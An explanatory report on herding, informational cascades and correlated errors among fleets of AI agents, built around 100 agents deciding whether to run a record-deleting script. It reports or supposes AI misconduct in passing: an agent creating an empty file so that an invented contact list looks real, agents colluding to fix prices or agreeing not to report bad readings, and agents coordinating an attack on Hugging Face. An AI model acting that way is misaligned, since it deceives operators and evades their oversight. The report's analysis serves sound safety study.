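# Correlated Behaviour Among Multiple AI Agents That Observe One Another

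## The question and a running example

Correlated behaviour among AI agents means that several agents make the same choice more often than they would if each decided alone on its own evidence. This is now a practical concern because a single company or laboratory can run hundreds of agents that see what the others have done. In the early 1990s, economists described similar behaviour among people in theories of herding, in which people who watch others choose may set aside their own knowledge and do the same. Agents may copy one another more or less readily than people do. Copying may lead them all to take a risky action, or it may keep them all from acting when some of them should. Unlike people, agents can also choose alike because they are all copies of one model.

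### Agents, operators and fleets

An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools over many steps. Software around the model runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out (by editing a file or querying a database, for example), and the model reads the outcome and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent. It also distinguishes an agent's design from its instances. An organisation can start many copies of the same design, and each running copy has its own context, which is the text it has received and produced so far. Two instances of one model are therefore two agents that have the same training but may have different information.

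The operator is the single person or organisation that all the agents work for. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement "singular governance", in which one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the medium through which the agents affect one another. This excludes agents of competing firms that meet in a market. Agents with one operator nominally share one goal, so a conflict of interest is not the obvious explanation when they go wrong together.

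Fleets of this kind commonly run under a lead agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a literature review, in which a lead agent splits the user's question among subagents that work in parallel. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team, with one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own isolated virtual machine, but they all shared a file repository and a database, in which they claimed tasks, left notes for one another and logged finished work.

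Other fleets have no lead. In some of the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the agents were peers who shared a forum. Many agents also share a medium without anyone having planned a fleet. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, and found that few had deliberately connected their agents, apart from coding tools that start several workers on parts of a task. But agents that served different employees could still come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code.

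The experiments in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) suggest that such a shared space can become a means of communication even if its operator doesn't think of it as one. The experiments gave agents a common store without telling them that it was shared or asking them to work together. One model coordinated through the store in 50 of 50 simulated worlds when its instructions included an ordinary reminder to check the workspace again before submitting, and in 1 of 50 without the reminder.

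### One hundred agents and a clean-up script

In the running example, a firm has divided its records among 100 agents. Each agent looks after one part and must decide whether to run the same clean-up script on it. The script permanently deletes files that it classes as redundant. Either it is safe on all 100 parts, or it has a fault that destroys needed records on every part, so the right choice is the same for every agent.

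Before deciding, each agent can make one check, for instance by trying the script on a copied sample of its own records. The check is right 70% of the time, whatever the truth is. Its result is the agent's private signal, meaning evidence that the other agents cannot see directly. They can see a shared log of which agents have run the script, but the log does not show what an agent's check found or whether the agent took that result into account.

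Suppose that the script is as likely to be safe as harmful before anyone checks, and that errors in the checks are independent. One reading of "safe" then raises the chance that the script is safe from 50% to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Each further reading of "safe" multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each reading of "harmful" divides them by 7/3. With 55 readings of "safe" and 45 of "harmful", the surplus of ten gives odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, that the script is safe. If the firm could see all 100 results together, it would almost never misjudge the script, because the mistaken readings outnumber the correct ones in only about one case in 110,000. But each agent has only one weak piece of evidence and a list of what the others did.

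Over-action means that more agents take a risky action than their pooled evidence justifies, and under-action means that fewer agents act, object or report than it justifies. In the example, the pooled evidence justifies either 100 runs or none, so both are easy to count. For now, the table covers the case where wrongly running the script is as bad as wrongly leaving it alone, so an agent on its own does best to follow its check.

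| | Script is harmful | Script is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that read "safe", on average | 30 | 70 |
| Runs that the pooled checks justify | 0 | 100 |
| Runs if each agent follows only its own check | about 30 | about 70 |
| Result | over-action by about 30 | under-action by about 30 |

Over-action and under-action are defined by the evidence, not the outcome. In the rare case where most of the 100 checks mislead, a fleet that runs a harmful script is unlucky rather than over-acting. A fleet can also over-act and under-act at the same time. Suppose the script is harmful, 60 agents run it, and none of the 70 or so agents whose check read "harmful" tells the firm. The 60 runs are over-action, and the failure to report is under-action.

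### The independent baseline

The pooled evidence sets the standard for what the agents ought to have done. Measuring the log's effect requires comparing their choices with the independent baseline, which is what the same agents choose when they cannot see one another. The table's third row is such a baseline, and it shows that about 30 agents destroy their records whenever the script is harmful, even with no log. If 60 agents run a harmful script when they can see the log, the log accounts for about 30 of those runs. If only 10 do, the log has prevented about 20 runs, although 10 is still too many.

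The baseline has to be measured, because it depends on how the agents weigh the stakes. Suppose destroying needed records is ten times as bad as leaving redundant ones in place. An agent should then run the script only if it is at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure that the script is safe. A single reading of "safe" makes it only 70% sure, so no careful agent acting alone would run the script, and the baseline would be zero. Thirty runs on a harmful script, which were unremarkable under equal stakes, would now be strong evidence that the agents were responding to the log.

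*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure a baseline carefully. For each of 13 models, the experiment had an "independent world" of 1,440 agents, who read the lyrics of newly generated songs and recommended the ones they liked without seeing other agents' recommendations. It also had 16 separate worlds of 720 agents, with the same model and the same 48 songs, in which every agent saw how many recommendations each song had already received. Because both kinds of world used the same songs and model, neither can explain a difference between them. Repeating the second kind of world matters because agents who watch one another do not supply independent data points, so 100 identical choices in one group may amount to little more than a single observation.

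Without a baseline, an operator can easily mistake identical behaviour for copying. If the 100 checks err independently and each agent follows its own check, the number that run a harmful script will fall between about 21 and 39 in 19 cases out of 20, and the chance that all 100 run it is negligible. An operator who finds 100 runs in the log can therefore conclude that something linked the agents' choices, but not that they copied one another. They may all have misread the same line in the script's documentation, in which case they would have run it even with the log switched off.

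Averages can hide this too. Suppose the agents' checks always err together, so that either all 100 read "safe" on a harmful script or none does. Over many harmful scripts, an average of 30 of the 100 agents still run the script, as with independent checks. But the firm now loses all its records three times in ten, instead of about a third of them every time. A firm that audits its agents one by one would find the same 70% accuracy in both cases.

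Agreement among the agents isn't very reassuring either. Gradient Institute, the Australian research group that prepared Reid and colleagues' study, explains in *scaling sameness* that when agents that share a model fail together, they all reach the same conclusion with high confidence and none raises a problem, so from outside the failure looks like success.

### Same model, observation, agreement

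Three sources can produce correlated choices in a fleet, and any of them could explain the 100 entries in the firm's log.

Agents that run on the same model can make the same choice without any contact with one another. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested this with groups of four separate calls to one model that could not communicate. Each call had to choose whether to take part in an activity, and the group did better the closer its participation came to one third. When all four calls received the same random identifier, groups were unanimous in 91% of cases with GPT-6 Sol and 88% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The same model mostly responded to the same identifier in the same way. The average rate of participation did not change, so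 checking agents one at a time would have missed the effect, as in the firm's audit.

Agents can be influenced by what they see other agents do. An agent whose check returns "harmful" sees a dozen entries in the log, concludes that the script must be safe, and runs it. Herding means that many agents choose alike because they observe one another's choices. It includes agents that treat those choices as evidence and agents that simply go along with the majority. Reid and colleagues describe a clear example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name instead of pointing out that there was no list. Every agent that later came across the file took its existence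 as proof that the list was real, and four agents searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist. These agents ran on models from more than one company, so a single shared model cannot be the whole explanation.

These two sources are easy to confuse because both involve the shared environment. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson distinguishes behaviour that spreads from agent to agent from behaviour that a feature of the shared environment triggers in many agents at once. In the firm's case, a misleading comment in the script is part of the environment and would affect even agents that never open the log. The log entries record other agents' choices, and their influence grows as more agents act. Hiding the log would remove the influence of the entries but not that of the comment.

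Agents agree when they go beyond observing one another and settle on a common plan, openly or tacitly, with each relying on the others to follow it. In one of Anthropic's simulated markets, for example, sellers used a private channel to fix minimum prices. The firm's agents might use notes in the log to decide that all will run the script at noon, or that none will report a bad reading. Operators often want agreement, and a fleet that divides up work through a database depends on it. Agreement becomes collusion when the agents jointly follow a plan that serves them and defeats the independence the operator relies on. If the firm wanted 100 separate judgements of the script, an agreement to decide together would prevent that, even if every agent meant well.

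An experiment can separate the three causes by comparing conditions. When the agents can't see the log, any correlation beyond what independent checks would produce comes from the model or something else they have in common. The change in correlation when the log becomes visible measures the effect of observation. Agreement is harder to isolate because agents can reach it through their actions alone, but a log that records runs and has no room for notes at least prevents them from agreeing explicitly.

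At the start of 2026, there was little evidence of correlated behaviour among agents outside experiments. In a February report that drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio and colleagues warned that agents with the same base model or the same tools might fail together, but added that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". This was partly because few firms had yet connected their agents on purpose, and partly because ordinary operation provides no baseline. A firm that runs its agents once, with the log visible, never learns what they would have done without it. The lack of a baseline is also a problem in the largest documented case since then, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

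## How a cascade starts when agents act in turn

Observation alone can lead all 100 agents to run a harmful script, even if every agent reasons correctly from what it can see. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed how this happens among people. In both papers, people choose one after another, and each person has some private evidence and can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

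The firm's agents fit this description if they decide one at a time, in a fixed order that they all know. A gap in the log then means that an agent declined to run the script. For now, running an unsafe script is again as bad as not running a safe one. An agent therefore runs the script if it is more than 50% sure that the script is safe, and tosses a coin if it is exactly 50% sure. Every agent knows that the others reason this way.

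### The first three agents

A "safe" reading multiplies the odds that the script is safe by 7/3. This factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the script is safe divided by its probability if the script is harmful. By Bayes' rule, another agent's action also multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, but an observer must first work out how likely the action was in each case.

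Agent 1 has only its own check to go on. It starts from even odds, so it runs the script if the check returns "safe" and declines if it returns "harmful". Its action therefore reveals the result of its check.

Agent 2 can treat agent 1's action as a second check. Suppose agent 1 ran the script. If agent 2's check also reads "safe", the odds that the script is safe are 49 to 9, and agent 2 runs it too. If its check reads "harmful", the two readings cancel and agent 2 tosses a coin, so it runs the script half the time.

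Agent 3 sees that agents 1 and 2 both ran the script. Agent 1's run is as strong as a "safe" reading, with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Agent 2's run is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. Agent 2 would run the script with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if it is safe and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it is harmful, a ratio of about 1.3. Together, the two runs put the odds that the script is safe at about 3 to 1, or 75%. If agent 3's own check reads "harmful", the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, or 57%. This is still above 50%, so agent 3 runs the script whatever its check reads.

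An informational cascade has now begun, meaning that from this point on each agent rationally ignores its own private signal and repeats what earlier agents did. Agent 3 would have run the script whatever its own signal, so its run gives agent 4 no new evidence. Agent 4 is therefore in the same position and also runs the script, as does every agent after it. A log with 99 runs supports the same 75% belief as a log with two.

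Two refusals at the start set off a cascade of refusals in the same way. If agents 1 and 2 choose differently, agent 3 can infer that their checks disagreed, and the process starts again from even odds.

### How often the cascade is wrong

Suppose the script is harmful and each check is right with probability q. Agent 1 wrongly runs the script with probability 1−q. Agent 2 then runs it too with probability (1−q) + q/2, which equals (2−q)/2. The first two agents therefore start a wrong cascade with probability (1−q)(2−q)/2. They choose differently with probability q(1−q), and in that case agents 3 and 4 face the same situation afresh. Adding up the chances over all pairs gives

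P(wrong cascade) = [(1−q)(2−q)/2] / [1 − q(1−q)].

If each agent's private signal is correct with probability q = 0.7, the chance of a cascade on the wrong action is 0.195/0.79, or about 25%. Cascades also start early, and the chance that none has begun after ten agents is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400.

| Accuracy of one check | Error of an agent acting alone | Error of agents late in the sequence |
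|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

The log therefore helps a late agent only a little, although all 100 checks combined would almost always give the right answer. When the script is harmful, the log reduces the average number of agents that run it from about 30 to about 25. But it also concentrates the losses, with nearly all 100 agents running the script in one case out of four and only a few running it in the other three.

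The order in which the evidence arrives matters most. If the first two checks read "safe" and the next two "harmful", everyone may run the script, while the same four readings in reverse order may lead everyone to decline. Banerjee illustrates this with 100 people choosing between restaurants A and B, when common knowledge slightly favours A. Private evidence favours B for 99 of them, but the one whose evidence favours A chooses first. The second person's evidence for B cancels the first person's evidence for A, which leaves the slight initial preference for A, and everyone goes to A.

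Giving the first agent a better check can make later agents less accurate. Suppose agent 1's check is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Agent 2 then always copies agent 1, whose check is slightly better, instead of tossing a coin when their checks disagree. Every later agent does the same. Late agents are then right 71% of the time instead of 75%, because they all rely on a single check. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues calls such early movers fashion leaders.

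### When the action is risky

When the two possible mistakes are not equally bad, the threshold t that an agent's belief must exceed before it runs the script is no longer 0.5. If wrongly running the script is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it alone, t is 0.9. If wrongly leaving it alone is four times as bad as wrongly running it, perhaps because the firm is about to run out of storage, t is 0.2.

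At t = 0.9, agent 1 declines whatever its check shows, so its refusal reveals nothing. Agent 2 therefore has only its own check to go on and also declines, as do the other 98. If the agents pooled their checks, three more "safe" than "harmful" readings would give odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. That is a 93% belief that the script is safe, which is enough to justify running it. If the script is safe, the 100 pooled checks would fall short of the threshold in only about one case in 19,000.

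At t = 0.2 the opposite happens. After a "harmful" reading, agent 1 is still 30% sure that the script is safe. This is above the threshold, so it runs the script, and so do the other 99 agents. If there were two more "harmful" readings than "safe" ones, together they would lower the belief to 16%, which should stop the agents.

Both outcomes occur because a single check cannot change the decision. With checks that are right 70% of the time, this is true for every threshold above 0.7 or below 0.3. Thresholds between those values produce ordinary but asymmetrical cascades. At t = 0.6, a single refusal at the start is enough to make every later agent refuse, because a later "safe" reading only brings the belief back to 50%. A cascade of runs takes two runs to start.

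| Threshold t | What the pooled checks must show to justify running | What the agents do in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | At most one more "harmful" than "safe" | All 100 run the script, safe or not |
| 0.5 | More "safe" than "harmful" | A cascade starts early and is wrong 25% of the time |
| 0.6 | At least one more "safe" than "harmful" | Late agents leave 38% of safe scripts alone and run 11% of harmful ones |
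| 0.9 | At least three more "safe" than "harmful" | Nobody ever runs the script |

At t = 0.2 and t = 0.9, the agents would make the same choices with or without the log, so copying does not explain why all 100 agree. The log fails to bring them any closer to what their pooled evidence justifies.

A cautious middle option can have the same effect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the theory, describes people who take turns estimating a quantity that is either 0 or 1. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and the penalty is the square of the error. If they may answer only 0 or 1, the first person follows the signal and reveals it. If they may also answer 1/2, the first person does so whatever the signal, because the certain penalty of 0.25 is smaller than the expected penalty of 0.3 for following it.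 That answer reveals nothing about the signal, so everyone afterward also answers 1/2.

Events can expose over-action but not under-action. If every agent runs a script that wrongly deletes records, the missing records will eventually reveal the mistake, but if every agent declines to run a safe script, nothing happens to show that they were wrong. Conlon, Healy and Yoon, in *Cascades with Ratings*, describe the same asymmetry among consumers who can read earlier buyers' reviews. Reviews can correct a cascade of buying, but once everyone has stopped buying there are no new reviews.

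### Seeing reasons instead of bare actions

All these results depend on agents seeing actions without the evidence behind them. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a setting in which everyone can also see the earlier signals. The two settings produce the same choices until a cascade starts. After that, an agent that can see earlier signals may still follow the majority against its own signal, but later agents can see that signal and use it. If the majority is wrong, contrary signals accumulate until agents switch.

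If every entry in the firm's log included the result of the agent's check, the twenty-first agent would have 21 results to go by, including its own. With equal stakes, it would choose wrongly less than 3% of the time instead of about 25%. At t = 0.9, a safe script would need seven or eight checks on average before the "safe" readings led by three and agents began to run it. A harmful script would reach that lead only about 8% of the time, and when it did, further readings would soon stop agents from running it.

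This works only if the entries contain the evidence itself. If an agent writes that the script "looks safe" because ten others have already run it, the comment adds no new evidence, and a later agent that counts it as a fresh check will be too confident.

Actions can also reveal more when agents have more options. Banerjee points out that herding does not arise when each choice fully reveals the evidence behind it, as when people can give any number as their best estimate. The firm's agents might, for example, run the script on a larger share of their records when they are more confident. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows that adding options can help a great deal, but less when signals are weak. With signals that are right 70% of the time, going from three possible answers to five cuts the typical error from 0.5 to below 0.2. With signals that are right 51% of the time, even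 49 possible answers are no better than three.

The agents' motives matter too. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm that people who copy do to those who choose later. People in his model ignore this harm because they gain only from their own choice. But the firm's agents all work for one operator, and an agent that cared about all 100 parts of the records would have a reason to act on its own check so that later agents could learn from it. In the equal-stakes case, agent 3 is only 57% sure that the script is safe after two runs and a "harmful" reading, so declining would do little expected harm to its own part and would give 97 later agents real evidence. The 2021 survey notes that altruistic agents could pass on information efficiently this way. However, the agents would have to know that the others were doing it, and an agent whose instructions mention only its own part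 of the records has no reason to try.

### Strong evidence

The checks in the example are all equally weak, so no single reading can outweigh the log after a cascade has started, and a wrong cascade is permanent. Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that the outcome with other kinds of evidence depends on whether private signals are bounded, a result described in the 2021 survey. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how strongly any one of them can favour either conclusion, and unbounded if a signal of any strength can occur, however rarely. Agents are certain to settle on the right choice eventually if signals are unbounded, but may settle on the wrong one for good if signals are bounded.

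Suppose that each check returns a score s between 0 and 1 instead of "safe" or "harmful". The probability density of a score is 1/2 + s if the script is safe and 3/2 − s if it is harmful. The highest score, 1, then favours "safe" by 3 to 1, and the lowest favours "harmful" by 3 to 1. Once the log alone gives odds better than 3 to 1, no score can change an agent's decision. But if the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, their ratio is s/(1−s), which can take any positive value. An agent that is 95% sure from the log that the script is safe will then still decline if its own score is below 0.05.

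Such a refusal strongly affects the agents that follow. A score below 0.05 has a 9.75% chance if the script is harmful and a 0.25% chance if it is safe, so a refusal is 39 times as likely in the harmful case. The next agent would have been 95% sure from the log that the script was safe, but after the refusal it is only 33% sure before it looks at its own score. A single refusal overturns a long run of agreement because later agents can infer that the agent that refused must have had strong evidence.

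The same reasoning explains why the error cannot last. If the agents' shared belief settled short of certainty, then with unbounded signals each further agent would still have a fixed chance of departing from the majority, and its choice would still carry some information. An endless series of such choices would make the belief certain, so it could not have settled.

This guarantee is about the long run, and a fleet of 100 agents may finish before it takes effect. In the example, if agents reading the log are wrongly 95% sure that the script is safe, each has less than a 10% chance of getting a score low enough to make it decline. The survey notes that for some kinds of unbounded signal, the expected time until the last wrong choice is infinite. In practice, a strong signal might come from an agent that reads the script's code and finds the faulty command. An operator can rely on such an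 agent to save the rest only if some agents read the code closely enough to find the fault.

### New public evidence

An informational cascade rests on very little evidence, so a little more can end it. Whether the log shows two runs or 99, it leaves the firm's agents 75% sure that the script is safe. If the firm announces that a test with only 57% accuracy found the script harmful, an agent whose own check also reads "harmful" becomes slightly less than 50% sure that the script is safe and declines to run it. Agents' actions then depend on their own checks again, so the log starts to carry information. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile for this reason. They calculate that with signals that are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade with probability 0.81 if there is no public news, 0.86 if one public signal arrives on average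 over the whole sequence, and 0.98 if ten do.

Once a cascade has started, public evidence can only help, because the agents' actions no longer reveal anything it could suppress. But if, before agent 1 acts, the firm announces the result of a test that is right 71% of the time, every agent follows the announcement, and the fleet does worse than the 75% it would have reached without it.

The standstill at t = 0.9 is harder to break than the cascade at t = 0.2. One public reading of "safe" from a test as good as the agents' own would bring an agent with a "safe" check to odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, which is still too low. An agent's check affects what it does only after two such readings. At t = 0.2, one public reading of "harmful" is enough. Excessive caution is not always harder to correct, but it is here because the threshold odds of 9 to 1 are further from even than those of 1 to 4.

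### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt first produced cascades in the laboratory in 1997. In such experiments, subjects take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenter has chosen. Each subject privately sees one ball from the urn, then makes a guess that later subjects can see.

Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *Fragility of Information Cascades*, ran a version of Anderson and Holt's experiment with 96 students in Strasbourg. Nine subjects guessed the urn in turn, each after seeing a ball that matched it two times in three. They earned 10 francs for a right guess and lost 5 for a wrong one. When the theory required subjects to follow the others against their own ball, they did so 69% of the time, a rate similar to Anderson and Holt's. However, the rate depended on how far one urn led in the earlier guesses. It was 24% for a lead of one guess, 64% for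 two and 100% for seven. A perfectly rational subject would have followed equally often in all these cases, since guesses after the start of a cascade carry no information.

The experiment also tested how fragile cascades are. A second group of subjects saw the same guesses but received a more informative ball, which matched the urn four times in five. In theory, they should always have trusted their ball. When it contradicted a cascade, they followed the ball only about a third of the time. They usually followed it when the cascade's lead was two guesses, but did so less than a sixth of the time when the lead was four or more. Koessler and colleagues asked some of the subjects how sure they were. Their confidence kept growing with each further identical guess, and was close to what it should have been if every earlier subject had followed their own ball.

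This is partly reasonable. Many subjects followed their own ball when the theory said they should not, so later guesses carried more information than the theory allows. But subjects still gave those guesses too much weight. As a result, long runs of agreement became harder to break instead of being fragile.

A herd can also form without a cascade, when people all choose alike but each would still change course on strong enough evidence. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, designed an experiment to tell the two apart. Subjects received private signals between −10 and 10. Before seeing their own signal, they stated a cutoff, above which they would choose one option and below which the other. A subject who set the cutoff at either end of the range would make the same choice whatever the signal, and was therefore in a cascade.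 A subject who set it inside the range was still using private evidence, even if the resulting choice matched everyone else's. The two cases can look the same in a log of actions, but only a herd that still uses private evidence can correct itself without outside help.

Weizsäcker (2010) pooled the results of earlier sequential experiments in *Do we follow others when we should?* and found that people followed their own signals more often than would have maximized their earnings. A 2013 reanalysis with more data by Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel found a smaller bias in the same direction, according to *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026). De Filippis and colleagues (2022) found that people overweight their own signal only when it conflicts with what others have done.

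Such a bias harms the individual but can help those who come later. If the firm's agents followed their own checks whenever the evidence cancelled out, instead of tossing a coin, the first two actions would reveal both checks, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 25% to about 16%. People who trust themselves a little too much keep adding some information to the record, so a fleet of agents without this bias might be more prone to wrong cascades than people are.

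Agranov and colleagues tested the value of seeing others' evidence directly, with 606 subjects. In the main versions, groups of eight guessed an urn's colour over 20 rounds, and each person saw a new ball every round that matched the urn's colour 60% of the time. Subjects who saw only the others' guesses did better than subjects who guessed alone, and subjects who saw the others' balls did better still. When subjects saw only guesses, groups of eight learned no faster than groups of four. Unlike in the firm's setting, the same people guessed repeatedly, but the result also suggests that adding more agents may bring little benefit when the log records only their actions.

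Contrary to the theory, subjects who saw both the others' balls and their guesses were right about 5% more often than those who saw only the balls, although the guesses added no information. They also agreed with one another more. Most of the gain came when the balls were almost evenly split and hard to count, and subjects relied on others who had perhaps counted better. Copying can therefore help agents that make mistakes weighing evidence, even when they can see all of it.

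People do badly at learning from earlier choices when those choices are based on some of the same information. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which four people moved at a time, each seeing only the choices of earlier groups. Four matching choices in one group may all reflect the same earlier choices, so a careful observer should discount them and sometimes do the opposite of the latest group. Subjects rarely did this, and on average they would have done better by ignoring everyone else. AI agents started in batches would face the same problem.

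How people pass on their views also affects whether others follow them. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010) let subjects either see the previous person's action or receive advice from that person. The two were equally informative in theory, but subjects were more willing to follow the advice than to copy the action. In all these experiments, every subject received a separate signal, so errors in their evidence were independent. Errors may not be independent when copies of one model run the same check on the same script.

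## Why copies of one model choose alike, and what that changes

A cascade requires a log, but copies of one model can agree without one. An agent's choice depends on its model, the text in its context and chance, because a language model usually draws each piece of its output at random from a set of probabilities. The firm's 100 agents share a model, so if they also receive the same instructions and read the same script, only chance and the differences between their records can lead them to choose differently. They can also make the same mistakes. If the model tends to write a test that checks only file sizes, most of the agents may write that test and miss the same fault.

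### What 100 correlated agents are worth

The correlation ρ between two agents' choices runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). Suppose that N agents each run the script with probability p, and that every pair has the same ρ. If a run counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, one agent's choice has variance p(1−p). The variance of the total is the sum of these N variances and of the covariances of all N(N−1) ordered pairs, each of which is ρp(1−p). This gives

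Var(number of runs) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ].

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. It measures how much more the total varies than it would with independent agents. Dividing N by it gives the effective number of independent agents, a formula that *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for votes among several answers from a model:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ].

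At ρ = 0.5, the average choice of 100 agents varies as much as the average choice of 100/50.5, or about two, independent agents. Adding more copies barely reduces this variation, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. The table applies both formulas to a case where each agent has a 30% chance of running a harmful script.

| Correlation ρ | Average number of runs | Standard deviation | Effective number of agents |
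|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 6.5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 33 | 2 |
| 1 | 30 | 46 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 halves the effective number of independent agents, and a firm comparing two agents would need tens of thousands of scripts to detect that correlation.

The correlation determines the size of the spread but not its shape. Two fleets could both have p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5 on harmful scripts. In the first, all the checks give the same reading on half of the scripts and err independently on the other half, so all 100 agents run a harmful script together 15% of the time. In the second, each agent takes its reading from a common source with probability 71% and otherwise makes its own check. About 80 agents then run a harmful script 30% of the time and about nine run it the rest of the time, but all 100 almost never do. A firm that could recover from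 losing 80 parts of its records but not all of them would need to know which fleet it had.

An estimate of ρ should also compare agents on cases with the same right answer. Agents with fully independent checks run about 70% of safe scripts and 30% of harmful ones. Over an even mix of the two, their choices have a correlation of 0.16 because all the agents are more likely to run safe scripts. This effect probably inflates an estimate in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), in which five different models labelled whether software packages use cryptography. The variance in the number of "yes" labels per package was 3.1 times what independent labels would give, which implies ρ of about 0.52 and 1.6 effective models. The calculation mixes packages that use cryptography with packages that don't, so part of the 0.52 comes from models correctly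 recognising the same packages.

### Copies that never meet

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much one model's answers vary by chance alone. They asked seven open-weight models whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, and collected ten judgments of each item. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgments therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and collecting more could not have raised that above two. Each model had a stable tendency on each item, which random sampling changed only slightly.

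Copies have more chances to diverge at random on longer tasks, but their failures still overlap. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave agents thousands of short assignments and used a program, not another model, to score whether each agent broke a rule. In one design, copies of a Mistral model received the same assignment and never saw one another's output. When at least one of two copies failed an assignment, both failed about 83% of the time. Replacing one copy with a different model cut this overlap by about 20 percentage points.

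The paper's headline figure is higher, at 90%, but it comes from a design in which the second agent worked from the first one's output. Both copies failed on 36.3% of assignments in that design, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Because a mistake could pass from one agent to the other, the 83% is better evidence of what copies do without contact.

Anthropic saw similar behaviour in open-ended work, where agents had far more options than yes or no. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs had no contact, so copying cannot explain the match between runs.

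In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Agents that make the same demands on a shared resource can do harm, unlike agents that pick the same title. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500. Choosing alike in a queue does harm even if each agent's choice would be sensible on its own, whereas the clean-up script has one right choice for all 100 agents, so choosing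 alike there does harm only when the agents are wrong.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. They could communicate, which may have contributed to the timing.

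Most of these observations are anecdotes without a baseline, and Anthropic did not give the same tasks to people. It expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude models. But it expects agents that face the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Correlation between different models

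Operators can also build a fleet from several models, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 items from each of three language datasets. At least 100 people had labelled each item, and a model counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of them. The nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. On one dataset, all nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, not the 99.99% expected of independent judges. The human annotators were not fully independent either, but they were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

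The evidence is mixed on whether errors are more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 language-model judges to check product data, and found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found that once two agents ran on different models, whether the models came from the same company made no reliable difference.

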